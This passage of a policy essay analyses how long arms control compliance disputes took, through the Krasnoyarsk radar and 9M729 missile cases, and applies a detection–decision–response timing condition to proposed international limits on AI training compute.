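# How long past arms control compliance disputes took to resolve, and what that implies for AI agreements

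## The stages of a compliance dispute and how to time them

In an arms control agreement, states limit certain weapons, or the activities that lead to them, on condition that the other parties do the same. Most of these agreements include some means of checking compliance, such as inspections, declarations, or a commission where one side can question the other. A compliance dispute begins when one party suspects another of cheating and ends when the violator undoes the violation or the agreement lapses. Researchers have proposed similar agreements for AI, such as a limit on the computing power a country may use to train an AI system, and these would have compliance disputes too. In both fields, the practical question is whether the response to a detected violation comes before the violator has what it wants.

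Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He returned to the point in January 1961 in the essay *After Detection—What?*, when the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect a secret test. "Detecting violations is not enough," he wrote. A government planning to cheat would also ask whether it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

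*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) describes how Iklé sorted and rated the possible reactions to a violation. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He divided military measures into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures bring back the military situation that existed before the agreement. He thought these deter poorly, because a cheater who expects nothing worse can only break even or win ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, for example through a long military build-up. They deter better, but the injured country has to pay for them and accept a renewed arms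 race.

An accuser today has somewhere to take an accusation, which Iklé did not foresee in 1961. Roberts counted more than 30 arms control measures that the United States had joined by 2001, many with their own bodies for handling complaints. The strategic arms agreements of 1972 set up a Standing Consultative Commission, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a Special Verification Commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the UN Security Council acquired large roles in nuclear disputes. These bodies may not make the response any faster, because each one adds a step, and Iklé himself expected violators to exploit the weaknesses of international organisations.

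### From violation to resolution

Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, breaks verification into three questions: can anyone detect the illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what should the response be? He treats detection as largely technical and the other two as largely political. He calls response "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes", citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

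Timing a dispute requires a finer division, with a date for each stage. The table lists six stages, with dates from an invented dispute. Countries A and B have agreed to cap the computing power they use for AI training, and B secretly starts building a data centre that would put B over the cap.

| Stage | What marks it | Invented dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Violation begins | The violator first does something the agreement forbids | Month 0 |
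| Detection | Another party or an inspectorate first has evidence of the suspect activity | Month 4 |
| First complaint | A party raises the matter with the violator | Month 6 |
| Finding | A government or international body formally states that the party broke its obligations | Month 11 |
| Response | Someone takes the first step meant to undo the violation or offset its advantage | Month 14 |
| Resolution | The violator undoes the violation, or the agreement lapses | Month 30 |

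The length of this dispute depends on where the count starts and stops. It took 30 months from the start of the violation to the resolution, eight months from the first complaint to the response, and three months from the finding to the response. All three figures are correct, so a writer can choose one that makes compliance procedures look quick or hopeless. In a real dispute that lasts a decade, the choice can easily change the answer by several years.

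The early dates are also the hardest to establish. Outsiders often learn when a violation began only long afterwards, if ever. Intelligence agencies rarely announce when they first detected something, and governments may withhold what they know. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of declassified American records, found that US leaders deliberately obscured nuclear violations when they believed that a state's progress was irreversible and would lead other states to cheat as well. In other cases they shared the information to reassure other states and organise punishment. A long gap between detection and public complaint can therefore be deliberate, and a count that starts from the complaint leaves it out.

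Delay can also have an innocent cause. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial, and such evidence takes time to assemble. Roberts adds that many American allies had come to distrust US evidence of violations, though he suspects that some found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

The end date is ambiguous because a response can come long before a resolution, and "resolution" can mean either that the violator gave in or that the treaty collapsed. Measuring from the start of the violation to the response shows whether the response came in time, but starting at detection is a fairer test of how well a procedure works once someone has evidence.

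### What the violator is racing towards

The length of a dispute means little unless we know how fast the violator is moving. In nuclear policy, the usual measure is breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) shows how much breakout time can change. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile so that breakout at its declared facilities would take at least a year. By May 2025, after Iran had gone well past those limits, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week".

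A bomb would have taken longer than a week, because the uranium still has to go into a working device. An American official estimated in 2022 that this step would take about a year, while the top US military officer said "several months" in 2023. The breakout figure also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, although US officials had thought it more likely to use a covert one. Negotiators used breakout time because it was a convenient measure for setting limits on enrichment. It is an incomplete forecast of when a country will have a weapon, since building the device can add most of a year.

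The endpoint of breakout is even less settled for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out particular prohibited AI activities, such as secretly producing advanced AI chips or building a covert data centre. It lists how long each would take as an open research question. But a country that has finished a hidden data centre does not yet have a dangerous AI system, much as a country with enough uranium does not yet have a bomb. In both fields, breakout time can be defined as the time a violator needs to get from its permitted position to the capability the agreement is meant to prevent, though someone has to specify that capability for each agreement.

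### The timing condition

The stages and the breakout time fit together in one inequality. Let D be the detection delay, from the start of the violation to detection. Let F be the decision delay, from detection to a finding, and R the response delay, from the finding to the response. Let B be the breakout time, counted from the start of the violation. The response comes in time only if

D + F + R < B.

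Detection (D), decision (F) and response (R) together must take less time than breakout (B). The response window is the breakout time left after detection, B − D, and F + R must fit inside it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a condition of the same form for a pause in AI development, replacing B with the time a trailing country needs to catch up with the paused leader.

Suppose B's breakout time in the invented dispute is 12 months. Detection took four months (D = 4), the decision seven (F = 7) and the response three (R = 3). The total is 14 months, so A responded two months too late. With better monitoring, A could have detected the data centre after one month, which would have cut the total to 11 months, within the limit.

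If the breakout time is six months, A would be late even if it detected the violation on the day it began, because decision and response alone take ten months. Better sensors or inspections can't help, since the delay comes from what governments do with the evidence. This example illustrates Iklé's argument and shows why the length of past disputes *after* detection matters so much for future agreements.

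Under IAEA guidance quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match "conversion time", the time needed to turn nuclear material into metal bomb components. The IAEA estimates this at 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium oxide, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched below 20 per cent. It also plans inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the manufacture of a bomb cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

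In the inequality, this makes D about equal to B. Inspectors who just met the standard would raise the alarm at about the time the violator finished its components, leaving almost no time for F and R. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that every plant exists and that the violator has already tested its processes, and they leave out transport and final assembly, so a real violator would probably be slower. Even so, this standard covers only detection. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* gives a stricter one that also accounts for the response. It calls verification adequate when it would reveal militarily significant cheating early enough for the other parties to cancel out the advantage.

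The condition fits a dash towards a threshold better than slow cheating, where the violator gains a little every month and there is no single date after which a response is too late. It also understates how long an effective response takes, because it counts only the time until the first act of response. Sanctions can take years to hurt, and a country that resumes its own weapons programme needs time to build the weapons.

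A late response can still deter. A violator that expects years of punishment may decide against cheating even if it would reach its goal first, which is why Iklé preferred punitive measures. This works only if the violator is still vulnerable once it has the capability, and whether that would be true of advanced AI is one of the main points in dispute. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) allows for both a world in which a lead in AI is temporary and one in which a large enough lead is decisive and lasting. In the second, a late response may come when the violator can no longer be punished. AI systems can also be copied, so although B closes its data centre in month 30 of the invented dispute, any system it has trained there can survive on other machines. Daley writes that an arrangement that detects a prohibited training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides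 "information, not a warning".

### Material breach and the legal ways out

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets the general rules for what an injured party may lawfully do once it has found a violation. Its Article 60 applies only to a material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Lesser violations do not count, and Ifft's examples include mistakes in declarations and missed reporting deadlines.

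In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. With more parties it gets more complicated:

- The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree, either towards the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one state's material breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example.

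Exercising these rights takes time. Under Article 65, a party that wants to suspend or end a treaty must notify the others of the measure it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. Unless they have accepted the jurisdiction of a court or tribunal, no one can issue a binding ruling on whether the breach was material.

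Many treaties also have a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after a notice period without proving a breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that some clauses require the departing state to disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision, and that the other parties may still dispute whether it left legitimately. A timeline of the dispute should include both the day the state gives notice and the later day when it is free to act.

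It seems to me a mistake to expect too much from these remedies.

Suspension and withdrawal are restorative in Iklé's sense, because they give the injured party back the freedom it had before the treaty. They do not stop the violator, and any punishment has to come from other measures, such as sanctions, Security Council action or a military build-up. The legal seriousness of a breach is also a poor guide to how urgently a state must respond, since a material breach can still leave years to do so. Roberts recalls that during the Cold War it became important to distinguish militarily significant Soviet cheating from violations that cast doubt on Soviet honesty but left American security largely unchanged.

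Four disputes, each run under a different procedure, provide dates to compare with the timing condition. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar (1983 to 1989), a Soviet installation that the United States challenged under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two governments negotiated without a judge. The dispute over the 9M729 (2008 to 2019), a Russian cruise missile, arose under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the accuser kept its evidence secret. In the noncompliance findings against Iran (2002 to 2006 and 2019 to 2025), IAEA inspectors reported to a board of governments, which could refer the matter to the Security Council. The return of UN sanctions on Iran (2020 to 2025) involved "snapback", a procedure that restored earlier sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

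## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989: talks between two governments with no judge

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the right to defend their whole territory against missiles, because a country with such a defence might feel safe enough to attack first. A nationwide defence needs interceptors, which a country can install fairly quickly, and large radars to track incoming warheads, which take years to build. The treaty therefore strictly limited radars. Under Article VI(b), each side could build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border can warn of an attack, but one deep inland, pointed across the country's own missile fields, might also direct interceptors to their targets, a role American officials called battle management.

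The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the negotiating instructions in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*. It was a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish. Another clause of the treaty, Agreed Statement F, allowed such radars inland for a few other purposes, including tracking objects in space, and the Soviet Union relied on that exception for six years to defend the radar.

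The rule about radar location was meant to prevent a quick breakout. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, Nitze and Timbie reminded Secretary of State George Shultz in 1988 that both sides had seen large radars as the slowest part of a missile defence to build. By contrast, according to a Pentagon report that Carlucci sent to the White House later that year in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*, the Soviets could set up the first sites of a newer interceptor system within about two months of breaking ground. If the radars were already standing, the United States would lose years of warning. For the same reason, Washington insisted that the Soviets demolish the Krasnoyarsk buildings and not just empty them.

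### A commission that could not rule

Complaints under the treaty went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which normally met twice a year. It consisted of an American and a Soviet delegation, each led by a commissioner, with no neutral member and no vote. A commissioner could state a complaint and dispute the answer, but the complaint stayed open until both governments agreed to close it.

The commission first discussed the radar in 1983. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, described the exchange from a leaked secret report. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty, and asked the Soviets to stop construction until the matter was settled. Starodubov refused, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track Soviet spacecraft. Ellis replied that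 it faced the wrong way to track their launches and landings, resembled radars the Soviets had declared as early-warning radars, and filled an obvious gap in Soviet coverage.

Ellis had the stronger argument, but this did not oblige Starodubov to act. By the summer of 1988 the Americans had raised the radar at eight commission meetings in a row. The proceedings were also confidential, which kept outside pressure low. In December 1986 a British minister told the House of Lords only that the Americans had not received a satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986).

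Some of Reagan's officials had little faith in the commission from the start. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, that it was a technical forum for dealing with ambiguities, whereas "the problem is violations". Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, also found that the administration heavily downplayed the commission during Reagan's first term. An administration with more faith in the commission might have got more out of it, but would still have needed Soviet agreement.

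### From detection to demolition

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| About 1979 | The Soviets start building | Violation begins |
| July 1983 | An American satellite detects the site | Detection |
| 1983 | Ellis asks for a halt to construction | First complaint |
| January 1984 | Reagan reports to Congress that the radar is "almost certainly" a violation | |
| February 1985 | Reagan reports that it is a violation | Finding |
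| 27 May 1986 | Reagan stops observing older limits on strategic weapons, citing Soviet violations in general | Response (general) |
| 24 December 1986 | A Soviet official concedes the violation in an internal note | |
| September 1987 | American members of Congress tour the site | |
| October 1987 | The Soviets halt construction | |
| By July 1988 | Washington refuses to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stands | Response (aimed at the radar) |
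| 19 July 1988 | Moscow offers to dismantle the radar on a condition | |
| August 1988 | Reagan decides not to declare a material breach for now, and a treaty review fails | |
| September 1989 | Moscow promises to dismantle the radar | |
| 23 October 1989 | The Soviet foreign minister admits the violation in public | |
| After October 1989 | The Soviets demolish the radar | Resolution |

The radar was large, but the Soviets had been working on it for about four years before an American satellite detected it. American satellites could then resolve objects a few inches across, but cloud and the long Arctic night hindered them, the Los Angeles Times reported. News of the detection spread within weeks. *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a Heritage Foundation paper dated 5 August 1983, already complained that the Reagan administration had been "strangely silent".

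The formal finding came more slowly. Reagan first called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, then took 13 months to call it a violation outright, 19 months after it was detected. Yet the two facts that mattered most, where the radar stood and which way it faced, had been clear to Ellis in 1983. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, writing after the first report, thought the two sides could resolve the dispute "in a number of negotiable ways". They resolved it more than five years later.

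By the end of 1986, at least one Soviet official agreed with the Americans. The National Security Archive, a research institute, has a note dated 24 December 1986 by Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans disputed Moscow's numerous explanations about tracking objects in space. Moscow kept publicly denying the violation for almost three more years. A single note does not show what the whole leadership believed, but better American evidence would probably not have shortened the dispute by much.

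In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress, their staff and two scientists spend four hours inside the site. The visitors thought the buildings were shoddy and at least two years from completion, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They concluded that an unfinished radar was not yet a violation. Zimmerman, a physicist, disagreed in *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* because the treaty also covered radars under construction. But Zimmerman described the buildings as a "fragile, hollow shell" with no equipment to send or receive signals. In October the Soviets announced a one-year halt to construction, and they did not resume it.

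### Why the Soviets chose the site and held out

The Soviets had a gap in their warning coverage to the northeast. To close it legally, they would have had to build a radar somewhere like Norilsk, in the far north, where the weather was brutal and there was no infrastructure to support construction. In *View from Russia* (1993), Savelyev and Detinov, two former Soviet arms control experts, wrote that the choice was made on economic grounds and that the leadership had no idea of the trouble it would cause. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, retold their account in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). After a long internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff swung the decision towards the inland site, with space tracking as the cover story.

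Former Soviet officials had an obvious interest in claiming an innocent motive, but the head of the CIA, William Webster, had reached much the same conclusion in 1988. He told Reagan that the Soviets probably needed to fill the gap and could not build on the periphery because it was "all wasteland up there". His remarks are in the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, the best record of the American debate. Twenty senators disagreed in a letter, which Powell passed to the president in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. They argued that the inland site sacrificed at least six minutes of warning time, which suggested that the radar was for battle management. American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it could do that job. The cost explanation seems more likely, but it did not help the Soviets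 legally, because Article VI(b) forbade building early-warning radars away from the periphery.

The cover story made the radar harder to give up, because dismantling it would mean admitting to years of false explanations. In October 1988, the Soviets handed the site to their Academy of Sciences as a space research centre. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times at the time that the dispute had become "very much a matter of 'face'" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's senior arms control official, had said something similar to the Americans in private that August. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on those talks, he conceded that the radar was in the wrong place, warned of a Kremlin faction strongly opposed to destroying it, and asked the Americans not to "rub its nose in it" if Moscow gave way.

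Moscow also hoped to get a concession in return for dismantling the radar. Its main worry was Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against missiles, including weapons in space, and it wanted both countries to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for a fixed period. It first asked for 15 to 20 years, according to Nazarkin (2021), and cut this to ten at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. In November 1987 six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, suggested dismantling the radar's equipment as a "last resort" if the Americans would promise to stay in the treaty for ten years (*Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, National Security Archive). Karpov made much the same offer in public in July 1988.

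The United States also had disputed radars. It had put a new phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland and planned another at Fylingdales in England, both outside its own territory. Washington argued that they were legal because older radars already stood there in 1972. Zimmerman, who had no sympathy for the Soviet position on Krasnoyarsk, thought Thule was "almost surely a violation". The Soviets had once proposed in the commission that each side accept the other's radars, but Washington refused. With no judge, neither government could get a ruling on the other's radars, and each could tell itself that the other was cheating too.

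### The 1988 debate over a material breach

The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and the third was due by October 1988. On 6 July Reagan met his senior advisers to decide whether to use the review to declare the radar a material breach. Everyone there accepted that the radar was a serious violation, and Reagan had been saying so in public for years. Declaring a material breach would have allowed the United States to suspend the treaty, but no agency was proposing to suspend any of it.

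Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci argued for the declaration anyway. He said that if Reagan did not make it, no future president would, and that "verification is worthless without compliance". Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviets to a burglar who has still committed a crime even if he climbs back out the window. William Burns, who was to lead the American delegation at the review, wanted to use the threat as leverage. The science adviser, William Graham, supported the declaration because he thought the treaty held back the United States more than the Soviet Union and that SDI would eventually require leaving it.

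Max Kampelman, a State Department negotiator, replied that "material breach" were magic words that everyone would take as preparation for withdrawal. General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there could be no material breach until the radar began operating. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser at the State Department, warned that the Soviets would use the Vienna Convention's procedures for objecting to a suspension and "we will be tied up for years", although the United States could already take proportionate measures without declaring a material breach. Webster also expected Moscow to use every available step to cause delay, though he personally thought the radar was a material breach.

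Shultz was travelling, and sent Reagan a message that such a declaration was "bad policy and bad politics". The Soviets had stopped building and were hinting that they might take the radar down as part of a strategic arms treaty. He added that the Soviets were better placed to deploy defences in the near term if the ABM Treaty collapsed.

The Americans had caused some of the delay. Graham pointed out that they had put off the review for nearly a year to give summit meetings a chance. Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, admitted that they had used the coming review to "kick this can down the road".

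Powell's staff raised two practical objections in *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*. Reagan would have to say what had triggered the decision, given that nothing about the radar had changed, and what the United States planned to do about it. The United States had no response planned, and earlier attempts to get the agencies to agree on responses to Soviet violations had mostly failed. In August Reagan approved the course in Powell's second memorandum. He would not declare a material breach before or during the review, but he kept the right to do so later. He also told the Pentagon to draw up possible responses by November.

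The review ended on 31 August without agreement. The United States said new nuclear arms agreements were "impossible" while the radar stood, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

More than five years after detection, Carlucci's Defense Department produced 11 options, which included keeping old submarines in service, deploying 50 more land-based missiles and refusing to attend the next commission meeting. All had drawbacks, and Carlucci saw "only limited military utility" in any of them. The department had already dropped the idea of postponing the retirement of two submarines, because they would run out of fuel in 1989. Carlucci thought the most fitting response was the existing refusal to conclude a new arms treaty. On 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in a diary entry included in a State Department *Editorial Note* on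 his last weeks that there was no time left to change the charge to a material breach.

Kampelman and Shultz had a good case against the declaration. It would have given the United States a right that it did not want to use, and it might have alarmed allies and Congress more than Moscow. The government's failure to prepare a response is harder to defend. Iklé had asked in 1961 what would follow detection, and in 1988 the government was still putting together a list of possible responses.

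### How close the radar was to working

Early estimates made the radar look like an urgent problem. In 1985 American newspapers reported that it would start operating in 1987 or 1988. On that schedule, it would have run for at least several months before the Soviets agreed to take it down.

The radar itself was far from finished. The visitors of September 1987 thought it was at least two years from completion, and in July 1988 Kampelman told Reagan that it was three to four years from operating. Webster, the CIA director, gave the same range for the repairs it needed. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports that Soviet experts also gave an estimate of three to four years at a meeting in Geneva that October. They had a motive to make the radar look harmless, but the CIA's figure matched theirs. If work had restarted in mid-1988, the radar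 could have begun operating in 1991 or 1992.

The radar was never finished, so the long dispute caused no direct military harm. Even a finished radar would not have been a missile defence. Herres told Reagan that the Soviets would have to calibrate it and connect it to other systems, and that by itself it added little to their ability to break out of the treaty. Graham thought this too relaxed. In his view the buildings alone, even without any equipment in them, had already used up much of the warning time the treaty was meant to provide.

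Slow construction and the Soviet halt of October 1987, not the commission, kept the radar from working. Ellis had asked for a halt about four years earlier. If the builders had kept to the schedule Washington expected, the talks would have been too slow to stop the radar from working.

### Why Moscow gave way

In September 1989 Shevardnadze met James Baker, the new secretary of state, in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and promised to dismantle the radar. As treasury secretary the year before, Baker had argued for declaring a material breach. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said it had taken the leadership some time to learn the whole truth, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*. That claim is hard to reconcile with Katayev's note, or with the proposal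 of November 1987, which Shevardnadze himself signed. The Soviet Union then demolished the radar, which dismayed some people at home. According to a translation held by The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, a Soviet publication received more than 100 letters about the demolition, one headed "Stop if it is not too late".

One explanation of the ending is that American persistence worked. Washington held to the same demand and turned down every substitute. The Soviets offered to trade the radar for Thule and Fylingdales, limit its power supply, run it jointly with the Americans and even fit it with American computer parts. By September 1988 the two sides were arguing about how much of it to tear down. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that month, the Soviets wanted to destroy the transmitter antenna but keep its building, while Burns insisted that both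 the transmitter and receiver structures be torn down.

Krepon stresses that Mikhail Gorbachev needed a treaty reducing strategic weapons and that the radar stood in the way. Shevardnadze told parliament much the same when he defended the decision as "opening the way to the conclusion of the strategic arms agreement". The other Soviet concession at Jackson Hole fits this explanation. According to the State Department, Shevardnadze stopped insisting that a strategic arms treaty depend on an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty. By then the Bush administration had quietly given SDI a lower priority and Congress was limiting its funding, so that promise was worth less to Moscow than it had been at Reykjavik.

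The threat to declare a material breach probably mattered less. Karpov made his public offer in July 1988, days after the press reported the split among Reagan's advisers. *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, in the Los Angeles Times, linked the two. But the Soviet leadership had discussed nearly the same terms eight months earlier, so the threat may have hastened the offer without improving its terms. Reagan never carried out the threat, and Moscow dropped its conditions in 1989 anyway.

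Gorbachev's wish for a treaty seems to have been a stronger cause than American persistence, although the two explanations overlap, since by 1988 the Americans were persisting largely by withholding the treaty he wanted. If they had given up, he might have kept the radar and still got the treaty. But their persistence had achieved little before he had a reason to settle. They complained at one commission meeting after another from 1983, and the Soviets kept building for four years.

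## The 9M729 missile, 2008 to 2019: an accusation whose evidence was kept secret

The Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal because of its location and orientation, both of which a satellite could photograph. Washington's next long dispute with Moscow was about how far the 9M729 missile could fly, which photographs can't show.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It also banned their launchers. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who ran arms control at the State Department under President Obama, explained in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that the treaty banned these missiles because they gave leaders no time to decide what to do.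 The ballistic missiles reached their targets very fast, and the cruise missiles flew below radar coverage.

### How the tests hid the missile's range

The treaty covered only land-based missiles. Ships and aircraft could carry cruise missiles of any range, and both sides could test those missiles from the ground, which is cheaper than testing at sea. Article VII, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, allowed such tests only if the launcher was fixed, located at a test site and used only for testing, and the missile was not meant for use on land.

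*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a statement Coats gave to reporters in November 2018, is the fullest public account of how Russia exploited this exception. According to Coats, the Russian design bureau Novator developed a missile, the 9M729, that closely resembled others it was working on. Russia first fired it from a fixed launcher to distances "well over" 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. An observer who saw only the long flights could take the missile for a naval one, while the short flights alone could suggest a legal short-range missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a long-range missile that it could launch from a vehicle.

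The American case therefore depended on showing that both kinds of test used the same missile. If they did, every missile of that type was illegal, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover "flying until fuel exhaustion", however short its test flights were.

American inspectors could not investigate on site because the treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. Gottemoeller believes that this left the treaty open to violation. But inspections had covered only sites on an agreed list, so they might have missed the 9M729 anyway.

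### From first test to withdrawal

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, last updated on the day the treaty ended. Coats thought Russia began developing the missile in the mid-2000s, but the violation began with flight tests, because the treaty did not forbid research that stayed on paper.

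| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests at Kapustin Yar | Violation begins |
| 2011 | US officials learn that the missile is ground-launched, and brief Congress late in the year | Detection |
| May 2013 | US officials raise the missile with Russia | First complaint |
| January 2014 | US officials brief a NATO committee | |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation | Finding |
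| November 2016 | The treaty's Special Verification Commission meets | |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | |
| Late November 2017 | Washington publishes the missile's name | |
| 8 December 2017 | Washington announces missile research and economic measures | Response |
| 12–14 December 2017 | The commission meets again | |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump says the United States will leave the treaty | |
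| 4 December 2018 | Washington declares a material breach and gives Russia 60 days | |
| 2 February 2019 | Washington suspends the treaty and gives six months' notice of withdrawal; Russia suspends it too | |
| 2 August 2019 | The US withdrawal takes effect and the treaty lapses | Resolution |

The dispute lasted about 11 years from the first test, or a little over six from the first complaint.

### Permitted test or banned test?

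American intelligence agencies saw Russia start testing a cruise missile in 2008. At a hearing in December 2015, Gottemoeller defended the American response over the next three years (U.S. House of Representatives, 2016). She said that Russia could have been developing a new naval or air-launched missile, which would have been legal, and that only later tests showed it was ground-launched.

Some Republicans suspected a political motive. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate had debated in 2010. At the hearing the chairman, Mike Rogers, confronted Gottemoeller with a newspaper interview in which she had apparently said that Russia was testing a ground-launched missile from 2008. She replied that the newspaper had got it wrong. Her explanation is probably right, since Coats, who served a Republican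 president, later described a test programme that would have taken years to understand.

How slow the United States looks depends on the detection date used. It had evidence of the tests in 2008, but apparently nothing to suggest that they were illegal until 2011. Critics who counted from 2008 said it took six years to reach a finding, but it took only about three years from 2011.

### Fourteen months of private complaints

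The administration briefed Congress in late 2011 but did not approach Russia until May 2013. The Congressional Research Service suggests that officials may have wanted more information and more time to analyse it. This is plausible, because they could hardly have reached a confident judgement from one or two launches.

Sources have given different dates for the first complaint. *The INF Treaty*, a NATO fact sheet from June 2019, dated it to July 2014, when the accusation became public. US officials consistently say 2013, and NATO (2019) gave the date as 23 May 2013 when it updated its timeline in August 2019. The July 2014 date leaves out 14 months of private talks.

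Those months gave Russia a chance to drop the missile without public humiliation, roughly what Karpov had asked of the Americans over Krasnoyarsk, but Russia did not take it. In July 2014 the State Department published its finding, and Obama wrote to President Putin proposing talks on how Russia could return to compliance. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the following year that Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory had influenced the decision to go public, according to Exchange Monitor. If he was right, worsening relations helped end the effort to resolve the dispute privately.

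### What the secrecy cost

The public finding of July 2014 included neither the name of the missile nor any evidence. Outside experts had to guess which missile it was. Some suspected the R-500, a shorter-range cruise missile, and others the RS-26, a ballistic missile. A third theory was that Russia had fired a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher. American officials eventually ruled out all three. Russia complained that the accusation contained no details.

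The United States had a reason to keep its evidence secret. At the 2015 hearing, Congressman William Keating worried that answering Russia's requests for more information would reveal American intelligence sources, and Coats later said that Russia was asking in order to find out how the United States had detected the violation. The Diplomat (2018) pointed to the nature of the tests as a further explanation. There may have been no single flight that proved the violation, in which case officials would have had to show publicly that they could match a missile in one test to a missile in another, and perhaps how they did it.

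James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, wanted the US government to release as much of its evidence as it safely could. He thought this would increase the diplomatic pressure on Russia, which could otherwise dismiss the accusation by saying there was no evidence.

By 2017 the Americans had privately given Russia the launch vehicle's internal Russian name, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Russia still denied that any such missile existed. The Trump administration then published the name 9M729 in late November 2017. NATO dates Russia's admission that the missile existed to 9 December, about two weeks after the name was published and forty months after the finding.

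Moscow already knew the name of its own missile, so making the name public made the difference. An earlier announcement would probably have ended Russia's first denial sooner, but it might not have saved much time overall. Russia immediately switched to saying that the missile existed and was legal, and it maintained that position until the treaty ended. To rebut the new claim publicly, Washington would have needed to release data on the long flights, its most sensitive evidence.

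### A commission that met twice

Either side could call a meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission to settle questions of compliance. Like the commission that handled Krasnoyarsk, it had no judge. After the Soviet Union broke up, it also included other former Soviet republics.

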